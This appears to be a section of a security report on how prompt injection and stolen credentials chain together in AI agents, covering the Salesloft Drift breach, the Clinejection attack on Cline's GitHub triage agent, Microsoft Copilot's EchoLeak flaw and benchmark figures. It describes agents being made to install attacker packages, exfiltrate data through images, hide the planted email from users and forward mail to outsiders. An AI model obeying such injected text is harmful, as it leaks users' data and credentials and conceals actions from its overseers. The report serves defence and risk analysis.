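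Estimates of the number of victims vary with what they count. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. In September, a second article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. CyberScoop and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, both refer to hundreds of victims. The figure of 22 is probably far too low because many companies never announce a breach, and the 700 includes organisations that may have lost nothing.

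The attackers needed only the stolen tokens. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce trusts OAuth tokens, so a thief can have lasting access without a password or multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). None of the published accounts mentions a planted document or a prompt injection. A model that resisted every injection would have made no difference, because the attackers sent their requests straight to Salesforce. The incident shows how much harm an attacker can do with stolen tokens, but not how often hijacked agents leak them.

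In Cloudflare's (2025) timeline, the attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and spent several days learning how Cloudflare organised its data and how much a user could export from Salesforce. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August. Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August.

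The attackers were probably looking for more credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that they searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Cloudflare searched the copied cases itself and found 104 of its API tokens, which let software use Cloudflare's services. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send secrets, but some paste them into support cases while trying to solve a problem. This creates an unplanned edge from the support archive to the customers' systems. Larkfield's graph probably needs the same edge. If its customers paste passwords into tickets, anyone with Dana's login can reach those customers' systems, and so can an agent that searches the tickets.

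Cloudflare also noticed that someone had tried to use a token belonging to one of its customers on 9 August, three days before the attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the attacker may have found it in the data of another Drift customer. If so, the attacker was already using secrets from one victim to try to reach others.

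### Short-lived tokens

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. This shortens the time in which a thief can use a copy. Suppose a token lasts for a time L, a thief copies it at a random moment, and the theft of data takes a time d, which is no longer than L. The chance that the token lasts long enough is

1 − d/L

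Copying Cloudflare's cases took 202 seconds. If a token were stolen at a random point in its lifetime, a one-hour token would stay valid long enough to copy them 94% of the time, and a five-minute token would 33% of the time. A one-hour lifetime therefore gives little protection against a thief who knows exactly what to take.

A short token lifetime would help more against an attacker who has to explore the system before stealing data. The attacker finished copying Cloudflare's data about 109 hours after the first login, so no single one-hour token would have lasted long enough. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week. If a one-week token were stolen at a random point in its life, it would remain valid for another 109 hours about 35% of the time. Replacing a secret also achieves little if the attacker can still read the place where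 the new one is stored.

Refresh tokens can cancel out much of the benefit of having access tokens expire. The Drift attackers stole both kinds, according to The Hacker News, so they might have been able to get new access tokens whenever the old ones expired. Some services issue a new refresh token after each use and reject the old one, which makes a stolen copy more likely to fail or to alert someone. MCP leaves decisions like this to whoever builds the tool server.

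A short token lifetime protects least against an attacker who controls the agent rather than a copied token. Larkfield could issue a new token for each diagnostic and let it expire after ten seconds. But if the planted ticket has already changed the agent's plan, Larkfield's software will issue a valid token for the attacker's task, and ten seconds is enough time to run a harmful script. The Australian Signals Directorate advises issuing credentials just in time for high-impact actions, but this prevents misuse only if a person or system checks the reason for the action first.

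### Narrow scopes and separate identities

A narrow scope reduces what an attacker can do while a token is valid. Larkfield could give the sub-agent a token that lets it run the export diagnostic and read one customer's log. In the graph, this token would lead only to the log, because the sub-agent couldn't use it to start other scripts, change code or publish a release.

Limited token scope contained part of the damage in the Drift incident. On 9 August, the attackers used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the tokens opened only the accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same companies. By contrast, the token for Cloudflare's Salesforce account could list every type of record and export the full text of support cases. A chatbot that takes messages from website visitors probably doesn't need to export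 years of cases.

Larkfield can only choose among the scopes a service offers. The NSA notes that users of the GitHub tool server give it blanket permission to act for them, so its tools may be able to read and write in all their repositories, private and public. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use an attack involving this server as their example of an agentic supply-chain vulnerability, but the breadth of the permission mattered at least as much as the server's origin.

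Scopes also restrict an agent's operations, but not the contents of what it reads. Cloudflare's support cases contained 104 tokens with permissions of their own, so even a token that could only read the cases would have exposed those tokens. Larkfield's log-reading token would have the same weakness if the invoicing software ever wrote a customer's bank key to its log.

Cloudflare recommends accepting a third party's credentials only from certain network addresses. This could stop a thief from using a copied token on a rented server, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent's requests come from the usual address.

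Larkfield could also stop lending the agent Dana's login. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing any agent that isn't in a register. It warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged or share among several agents. With a separate account, the agent would appear in the logs under its own name, and Larkfield could disable it without locking Dana out.

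A separate account can end up with more access than Dana has. If the agent serves ten support employees who handle different customers, its account needs access to all those customers, and Dana could use it to open records that she isn't allowed to see. So could a ticket that she asks it to read. Larkfield can prevent this by allowing an action only if both the agent and the current user have permission for it:

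allowed actions = P(agent) ∩ P(user)

Here P is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. In the payroll example, the engineer is allowed to open the payroll project, so the rule would help only if Larkfield left payroll out of the agent's own permissions. It wouldn't help when the job requires the permission the attacker wants to misuse, such as emailing customers.

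### Publishing without a stored secret

The most valuable secret on many build servers is the one used to publish releases. Some package registries, including PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, offer trusted publishing, which lets developers publish without storing such a secret. The developer first tells the registry which repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the signature, compares the statement with the developer's rule and returns a token that can be used to publish the package for a few minutes.

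Larkfield could set up its update service in the same way and remove the build token's permission to publish. A script that printed the build server's environment variables would then expose no credential that could publish a release the following week.

But the registry checks only which workflow sent the request, not who wrote the code being published. An attacker who can change the code in the repository can let the normal workflow publish it, and one who can run a script during the release may be able to request a publishing token directly. The people who got into Salesloft's GitHub account were able to set up workflows there. With the same access to Larkfield's repository, they might be able to alter the approved workflow and wouldn't need to steal a publishing token.

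Larkfield could require an engineer to approve each release before the build service provides the signed statement. It could also run releases on a machine that the support agent's scripts can't use. Both measures remove edges from the graph, whereas trusted publishing alone mainly removes a secret that an attacker could copy.

### Revocation

When Larkfield learns that someone has copied a token, it can revoke the token, and the service will then refuse it. But Larkfield has to find out in time. Salesloft revoked tokens three days after the attacker had copied Cloudflare's support cases, and Cloudflare didn't yet know that the notice on Salesloft's website concerned it.

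Revocation also has to cover every stolen credential, and the victims may not know which ones were stolen. Salesloft first indicated that the thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, eight days after the revocation, Google's investigators advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. CyberScoop reports that Salesloft replaced the keys it managed centrally, but that customers who had connected through API keys had to revoke those keys with each of the other providers. Cloudflare had to write its own scanning software to find the 104 tokens in its support cases.

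Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. This is faster, but a token that its owner has revoked keeps working until it expires. Saved permission decisions cause a similar problem. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented cases, a support agent keeps relying on permissions approved at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the agent to manage customers' accounts, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends checking identity and permission again for every request. Revocation then takes effect sooner, but each call needs an extra check and a central service has to keep running.

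Larkfield could cancel its build token within a minute of discovering a malicious release. But customers' computers that had already installed the release would keep running it, and any bank keys it had copied would work until each customer replaced them.

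## Documented attacks from first step to last

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had a real malicious release like the fictional one at Larkfield. Developers use Cline inside a code editor or, in a separate version, from the command line. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of the command-line version, using a token that had probably leaked through an AI agent. Public records show most of what happened and when, but not exactly how the token was stolen.

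### An agent that sorted bug reports

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated workflow that started an agent whenever someone opened an issue. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse the issue and write a first response. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

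Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness later that month. An attacker could write a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can automatically run scripts written by the package's author, so the agent would have no chance to inspect the code first. The package's address could begin with the name of Cline's own repository but lead to code in someone else's copy of it.

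When Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, the agent ran the command in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. By contrast, strong attacks on the same model in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. Developers install packages all the time, so the coding model probably didn't treat the request as suspicious.

### From the agent to the publishing tokens

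The agent's workflow couldn't change Cline's code and held no publishing tokens. Khan found that it directly exposed only one secret, a key for Anthropic's service. Someone reviewing only this workflow might reasonably have expected a hijacked agent to do little harm.

But the workflow shared a cache with Cline's release process. GitHub lets workflows save files, such as downloaded packages, so later runs don't have to fetch them again. Willison points out that the issue workflow and the nightly release workflow used the same name for their saved packages. A workflow can also read and write the cache even if its configuration doesn't mention caching.

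An attacker can't overwrite a saved cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache grows past 10 GB. An attacker running code in the issue workflow could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then save malicious ones under the same name. The nightly workflow, which had access to the publishing tokens, would load the malicious packages at about 2 a.m. UTC. Before 20 November 2025, GitHub deleted old entries only once every 24 hours, which made the attack much harder. Cline added its agent a month after GitHub began deleting them more often.

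The nightly workflow published test versions, but its tokens could also publish ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a token to the publisher instead of to one extension. The npm registry can limit a token to one package, but Cline published its nightly and ordinary command-line versions under the same package name. A graph like Larkfield's would have contained a path from a public issue title to the computers of Cline's users, and the edge through the cache would have been the easiest to overlook.

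### Five weeks without a reply

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email, and tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun replacing its credentials.

Someone else had apparently found the weakness by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from Cline's real repository. An unknown account had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, using the title to tell the agent to install a package from a copy of Cline's code that the account had made 12 minutes earlier. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

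Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury thinks the attacker learned the method from it. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release runs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a trace of cache poisoning.

On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan by email that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old publishing token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the team had checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one.

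### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous version was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, so the release was up for about eight hours.

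Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that StepSecurity, which monitors package releases, flagged the version 14 minutes after it appeared. Unlike earlier releases, which had come through trusted publishing with a signed record of their origin, this one came from an ordinary user account without such a record. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, concludes from the registry's data that Cline had enabled trusted publishing but still allowed publishing by token. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but anyone with the token could avoid that step by publishing directly to npm.

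Likhith and Plate disagree about how much harm the release did. Likhith calls OpenClaw a "particularly dangerous payload" because it can run permanently in the background with access to files and commands. Plate points out that the release didn't start it in the background, and considers the attack closer to a prank. Plate's assessment fits the release better, since Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do after someone sets it up. But the attacker chose a harmless package, and the same installation step could have stolen users' credentials, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out.

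The next table matches each step with the weakness it exploited and a control that would have stopped the attack there. The dates for the cache and the tokens are probable but unconfirmed.

| Date | Step | Weakness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 21 December | A stranger's issue title enters the agent's prompt | Indirect prompt injection | Run the agent only on issues from trusted contributors |
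| From 21 December | The agent installs the attacker's package | Excessive agency | Remove the tools for running commands and changing files |
| 28 January to 3 February | Malicious files pass from the issue workflow to the nightly release | A cache shared between workflows | Use no cached files in workflows that hold publishing tokens |
| 28 January to 3 February | The nightly workflow exposes tokens that can publish ordinary releases | Supply-chain credentials with too wide a scope | Publish nightly versions under a separate name and publisher |
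| 9 February | The exposed npm token stays valid | Incomplete revocation | Check that the old token no longer works |
| 17 February | The token publishes a release outside the normal workflow | A long-lived supply-chain credential | Accept releases only through trusted publishing |
| 17 February | Users' computers install the release | Immediate trust in new versions | Wait two days before installing a new version |

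All these controls would have worked even if the agent had followed every instruction it read, but some would have made it less useful than others. Running the agent only on trusted contributors' issues would have defeated much of its purpose, since Cline wanted help with reports from the public. Removing the shell tool would have done little harm, because an agent can sort issues without installing software. Khan recommended removing the tool and separating the caches and the nightly credentials.

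Separate nightly credentials would have protected users of the ordinary releases, but not people who installed the nightly versions. Likhith recommends the two-day wait because people usually detect malicious packages within a day. The wait would have worked here, though it delays urgent fixes and depends on somebody else inspecting the package first.

Cline could also have acted on Khan's first report in the 27 days before the suspicious issue. Once Khan had published, removing the workflow took less than half an hour.

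### How the token was taken

Khan demonstrated only the first step, getting the agent to run a stranger's code, on the copy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a later statement in which Khan denies running overt tests on Cline's own repository. Khan worked out the remaining steps from Cline's configuration files and had used the same caching method in earlier disclosures.

In its post-mortem, Cline confirms that any GitHub user could trigger the agent, which could run shell commands, that the two workflows shared a cache, and that the nightly workflow had access to publishing secrets. Cline also confirms that it failed to revoke the npm token and that someone used it on 17 February. But Cline describes the route through the cache as one an attacker could have taken, and doesn't say that the token was stolen that way.

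SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, but The Hacker News (2026) describes Khan's route and writes that "this is exactly what happened". Bargury's reconstruction makes that likely, because it shows that someone tried the injection on the real repository shortly before the nightly runs began to fail. It doesn't establish the later steps, because the account deleted the scripts that its package downloaded and no public log shows the token leaving Cline's systems.

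It is also unclear whether the person behind the January issue published the February release. Bargury believes so, and suspects a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The account had recently probed a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for security researchers to test, and the release did no obvious damage. But someone else might have bought or found the token.

Cline removed the vulnerable workflows on the day Khan disclosed the flaw, so an attacker who used Khan's route must have taken the token before then. Only the publication came eight days later. These dates rule out a common version of the story, given in Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure.

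### The figure of 4,000 machines

Many accounts of the attack, including *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, give 4,000 as the number of victims. The figure comes from StepSecurity, but Likhith reports roughly 4,000 downloads, not machines.

npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every successful delivery of a package file. The count therefore includes automated build servers, mirrors that copy the registry, and robots that download every package for analysis. Security companies' own scanners may account for some of the 4,000. A build server may also download the same package many times, and a company that keeps its own copy could install it on many machines after a single download.

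The 4,000 downloads are also close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The 4,000 therefore probably include the usual mixture of downloads by people and machines. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News, so some computers did run the added instruction, but no public source establishes how many.

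### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which an outsider could make Copilot leak private data just by sending an employee an email.

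*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack through Copilot's defences. The email sits in the employee's mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and the search retrieves the email. The email's instructions tell Copilot to find the most sensitive details in its context and put them into a web address in the answer. If the employee's software requests that address, the data reaches the attacker's server.

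Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, but the researchers worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. Microsoft also filtered outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed a less common link format that puts the address at the end of the text. At this stage, the employee still had to click the link for the attack to work.

To avoid needing a click, the researchers had Copilot include an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, which should have blocked the attacker's server. But one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through Teams. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would see only what looked like a broken image.

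This is why Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click". The employee still has to use Copilot and ask something that makes the search retrieve the email, so the attacker can't be sure when or whether the attack will happen. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that retrieval can be a real obstacle.

Aim Labs reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the public announcement on 11 June, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Cline's users had to update the program themselves and remove OpenClaw if they didn't want it.

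Giving Copilot fewer tools would have done little to prevent the leak. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, and the attack needed it only to search and to write an answer. The chat window sent the data out when it automatically loaded the image. A stricter limit on outgoing requests would have stopped the attack without any change to the model.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents. They report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Excluding those messages would keep the malicious email from reaching the model, but Copilot would also miss useful information from customers and suppliers. At Larkfield, it would remove nearly everything the support agent is meant to read.

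EchoLeak involved an inherited permission but no supply-chain credential. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so an attack through one mailbox could steal only that person's files and messages. Cline's token could put new software on the computers of everyone who installed the next release. A theft like EchoLeak could lead to wider access if the employee's files contained passwords or tokens, as Cloudflare's support cases did.

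Reddy and Gujral make the doubtful claim that EchoLeak is the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to take data from a production system. No victim is known, and similar weaknesses had appeared before. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks seen in "a dozen different products". The earlier attacks he describes sent the data when somebody clicked a link, so EchoLeak was a real advance because it needed no click.

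### Thirty-six attacks in seven stages

A survey from January 2026 compares 36 incidents and studies dating from February 2023 onwards. Its authors divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from a model that security teams use for conventional intrusions:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its safeguards.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model finds out what data and tools it can reach.
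4. Persistence: the text survives to affect later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker can send the hijacked system new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, runs code or does some other intended harm.

An attack can skip stages, so the researchers count how many each one includes:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more |
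|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

No attack included more than five stages. The survey's summary gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while its table adds up to 22. Its text gives two five-stage attacks for 2024, while the table has three. These differences are too small to affect the overall pattern.

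The researchers conclude that attacks have steadily grown longer, but the 36 cases aren't a random sample. Researchers tend to publish attacks that are new or serious, and a simple injection that was worth reporting in 2023 might not have been by 2025. Most of the cases are also demonstrations, so the counts reflect what researchers have shown to be possible more than what criminals usually do.

The numbers are also small. If the 2024 share had stayed the same, about 12 of the 21 most recent cases would have had four or more stages, and 15 actually did. The increase since 2023 looks much larger, but it depends on three early cases.

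A higher stage count doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful attack. EchoLeak has four stages partly because the survey counts an email waiting in a mailbox as persistence. Two other attacks have only three, although both let the attacker run software on the agent's machine and control it remotely. The survey doesn't count that remote control as a stage because it came from conventional malware, not from the text the model read. The Cline release came too late for the survey. It would be hard to classify for the same reason, because the cache and the tokens belonged to ordinary build software.

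The counts for lateral movement are more useful for judging how far an attack can spread. Lateral movement appears in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 since then. Seven of those 21 cases involve coding assistants, which often have access to a developer's credentials. The researchers also rated existing defences and found only three kinds that address lateral movement.

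### Has any incident contained all four links?

No public incident clearly contains all four links in the strict sense. A search would have to select the planted text from a corpus, the agent would have to obey it, a permitted tool would have to act on it, and a credential would have to carry the effect into another system. The best-documented cases each lack at least one of these, or contain it only in part:

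| Case | Retrieval | Injection | Action | Use of a credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 | No, the workflow handed the title to the agent | Shown on a copy, probable on the real repository | Shown on a copy, probable on the real repository | Yes, a publishing token |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in the researchers' tests | In part, because the chat window sent the data | In part, because the employee's access was used only to read |
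| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, stolen OAuth tokens |
| Fake Sentry errors, 2026 | In part, because the agent fetched a list of errors | Yes, in controlled tests | Yes, in controlled tests | Possible, because the package could read the developer's keys |

The attack on Cline didn't need corpus poisoning. Every new issue started the agent, so the attacker didn't have to compete with other documents for a place in the search results. Hybrid search, reranking and a cleaner corpus would therefore have made no difference.

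A research worm from March 2024 probably comes closest to the full chain. It was an email containing instructions for AI mail assistants to copy it into their outgoing messages. The assistants stored the email in a searchable database, retrieved it later and sent it to new victims, using the mail access they already had. This was an experiment with assistants of that time, not an attack on an organisation.

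The lack of a publicly documented complete attack is only weak evidence that none has happened. Bargury could recover the deleted Cline issue because a separate public archive records activity on GitHub. No outsider keeps such a record of Larkfield's private ticket database. If a planted ticket led to a stolen token there, Larkfield might find the token's misuse in its logs and never connect it to the ticket.

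## How the risks combine

A sceptic would say that the lack of a public incident with all four links is only to be expected. An attacker who needs four things to go right can fail at any of them, so a long chain should be rarer than any single weakness in it. Suppose each link at Larkfield works 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four work is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

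or one attempt in 10,000. On this view, four mediocre controls add up to a good defence, and Larkfield should worry more about simple attacks than about long ones.

Requiring another step can never make an attack more likely to succeed, and a control that reliably blocks one step stops every attack that needs it. *SearchInject* (2026) reports that all 104 planted items reached the top five search results, but it confirms no hijacks of the two small models tested. About 4% of cases remained unresolved, but near-certain retrieval gave the attacker almost nothing against these models. This may partly be because the models were too weak to follow the attacker's instructions. They answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly, and some responses that first looked like hijacks lacked the simple cipher the attacker had asked for.

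### When one link makes the next more likely

Multiplying four separate rates gives the right answer only if the links are independent. The general rule is

P(all four) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × P(L₄ | L₁, L₂, L₃)

where L₁ to L₄ are retrieval, injection, action and the use of a credential, and the bar means "given that". Each term is the chance that a link works when all the earlier ones already have.

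At Larkfield, these conditional chances may be much higher than the rates each team would measure on its own. The support department could monitor the agent for a month and find that it almost never requests a harmful script, yet the agent does request one once the model has included the planted ticket's advice in its plan. The tool server checks only the form of that request. When the script runs on the build server, it can read the token already stored there.

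Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first two links still work 10% of the time, but that the third works 80% of the time once the second has, and the fourth 90% of the time after that. The chance is now

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0072

or 0.72%, which is 72 times the sceptic's figure. The attacker still fails more than 99 times in 100, almost always because the search doesn't return the ticket or the model doesn't obey it. After that point, very little at Larkfield would stop the attack.

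Two sets of measurements suggest that 10% isn't an absurd figure for the injection link. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, a judging model classified 19.6% of attacks as having compromised the agent, on average across the models tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the full account of the Gray Swan competition, reports success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% for the 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so these rates cover more than one link. The competition's attackers could see the whole conversation, which Larkfield's attacker could not.

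### A hundred attempts

An attacker can send more than one ticket. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 1%. That rises to about 51% if each attempt has a 0.72% chance.

The 51% is probably too high for any particular company, because attempts on the same system tend to fail for the same reason. If one system in ten is vulnerable, with a 7.2% chance of success per attempt, and the other nine are immune, the average success rate is still 0.72%. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen system succeeds is then only about 10%.

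| Illustrative assumption | One attempt | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent links at 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Last two links at 80% and 90% | 0.72% | 51% |
| The same average, with one system in ten vulnerable | 0.72% | 10% |

An attacker who can try the same attack on many companies doesn't lose much from this, because some of those companies will be in the vulnerable tenth. The table also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. The adaptive attackers in earlier tests did learn, so their later attempts would have a better chance than their first.

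### Other routes and shared causes

So far there has been only one way through. If an attacker has m independent routes to the same result, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

Larkfield's agent might take a malicious instruction from a planted ticket, a new customer's message or a poisoned note in its memory file. If each route carries a 0.72% risk, the total risk is about 2.1%. Completely blocking one route therefore removes only about a third of the risk, and less if the attacker switches to another.

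Leong (2026) observed this kind of switch in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. In the experiment, an agent searches a corpus containing a fake compliance memo and saves the memo's rule to its memory. The rule requires the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user begins a fourth by asking the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the material to an unauthorised address. Removing the tool that reads stored memories cut the attack's success rate to 0% for eight of nine open-weight models, with 40 runs each.

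In a further test on Amazon's Bedrock service, however, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI bypassed the same defence in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. They could no longer read the rule from memory, so they searched the corpus again and found the memo. A value of zero for the memory link would therefore have been accurate for most of the first group but far too low for these three models.

Layers of defense can also fail together. Suppose Larkfield puts a classifier in front of its main model, and each misses 10% of injections when tested alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of injections get past both. If the main model misses 60% of the injections that the classifier misses, 6% get past both, because the main model stops only 40% of the injections that reach it instead of 90%.

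The competition results give some reason to expect this. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who has found a way past the stronger of two models may therefore need little more work to get past the other. These results are for transfer between agents, not between an agent and the classifier guarding it, so the 60% remains a guess.

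Some shared causes have nothing to do with models. The agent uses Dana's login for both tickets and email, so one badly scoped login would weaken both "search permissions" and "email permissions", even if Larkfield listed them separately in a risk register.

### Rare attacks with large losses

A low probability of success is reassuring only if the loss is also limited. Suppose Larkfield has 2,000 customers, and an attack that doesn't reach the build token harms one of them, for example by emailing out that customer's invoices. If the attack needs only three links, and each works independently 10% of the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts and harms an average of 0.001 customers per attempt.

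The full chain succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but the build token's reach includes every customer's computer. If a malicious release harmed all 2,000, the average harm would be

0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.2 customers per attempt

With the sceptic's own figure, the longer attack is ten times less likely but does 200 times as much harm on average. With the 0.72% figure, it harms an average of 14.4 customers.

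Harming every customer is a worst case, since some wouldn't have installed the update before Larkfield withdrew it. But the comparison would favour the longer attack even if only one customer in 50 installed it. Reach affects this calculation more than most of the probabilities do. It's also easier to find out, because Larkfield can draw its own graph but can only guess how often a stranger's ticket will fool the model.

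### Two links measured together

These numbers are invented, but Chang and colleagues showed how retrieval and injection combine in practice by testing complete agents on the Enron mailbox described earlier. They ran each experiment five times on ten questions, or about 50 runs per result. The single agent could search the mailbox, send email, read the contact list and run Python code. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

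One planted email tried to make the agent put a phishing link in the messages it sent. When the attacker had only copied the user's question into the email, the search returned it 56% of the time and GPT-4o sent the link in 38% of runs. An agent can't obey an email it never retrieved, so the success rate once retrieved must have been about

0.38 / 0.56 ≈ 0.68

The optimised prefix then raised retrieval to 100%. If the prefix affected only retrieval, the attack should have worked about 68% of the time, and it worked 66% of the time. Putting the attack text straight into the context gave 77%, which is also consistent with that assumption because results varied by 11 to 17 points between repetitions. In this case, improving retrieval raised the attack's success rate by about as much as multiplying the success rates of the links predicts.

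The same calculation works less well for GPT-4o-mini. It sent the link in 51% of runs with retrieval at 63%, which implies a rate of about 81% once the email is retrieved. With the prefix and perfect retrieval, it sent the link in only 64% of runs. The difference could be chance, or the jumble of words at the top of the email could make the rest less convincing, in which case the prefix helps the email get retrieved but makes the model less likely to send the link.

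The table shows the percentage of runs in which each attack succeeded. In the last two columns, the search returned the planted email at least 98% of the time.

| Attacker's goal | Model | Text placed in context | Found with prefix | Found with prefix and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a phishing link | GPT-4o | 77 | 66 | 84 |
| Send a phishing link | GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 64 | 74 |
| Email all contacts | GPT-4o | 100 | 92 | 98 |
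| Email all contacts | GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 58 | 84 |
| Run code, one agent | GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Run code, one agent | GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 26 | 22 |
| Run code, several agents | GPT-4o | 58 | 72 | 80 |
| Run code, several agents | GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 42 | 36 |

The three numbers in each row would be about equal if it made no difference how the text got into the context, and in some rows they are. But a tester who checked only whether GPT-4o-mini would run code placed directly in its context would have reported 4%, when the full attack worked about a quarter of the time. For phishing, the same kind of test would have made the model look more vulnerable than it was. Chang and colleagues conclude that testing the injection link separately can understate or overstate the risk, and the table supports this.

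### From one agent to several

Adding agents makes the largest difference in the table. The planted email contained instructions to run a Python script that copied the user's SSH keys, which allow login to other computers without a password. GPT-4o did this in 2% to 4% of runs as a single agent with a retrieved email, and in 72% to 80% as part of a team in the two versions with the prefix. In the team, one agent searched the mailbox, another wrote code, a third ran it, and an orchestrator passed work between them.

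Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code had too little context to reject it. It received Python from another agent, without the planted email or the user's question, and handled it as an ordinary task. If they're right, delegation raised the conditional chance of the third link by removing the evidence that would have lowered it. Larkfield's sub-agent would be in the same position, since it receives neither the old ticket nor Dana's request.

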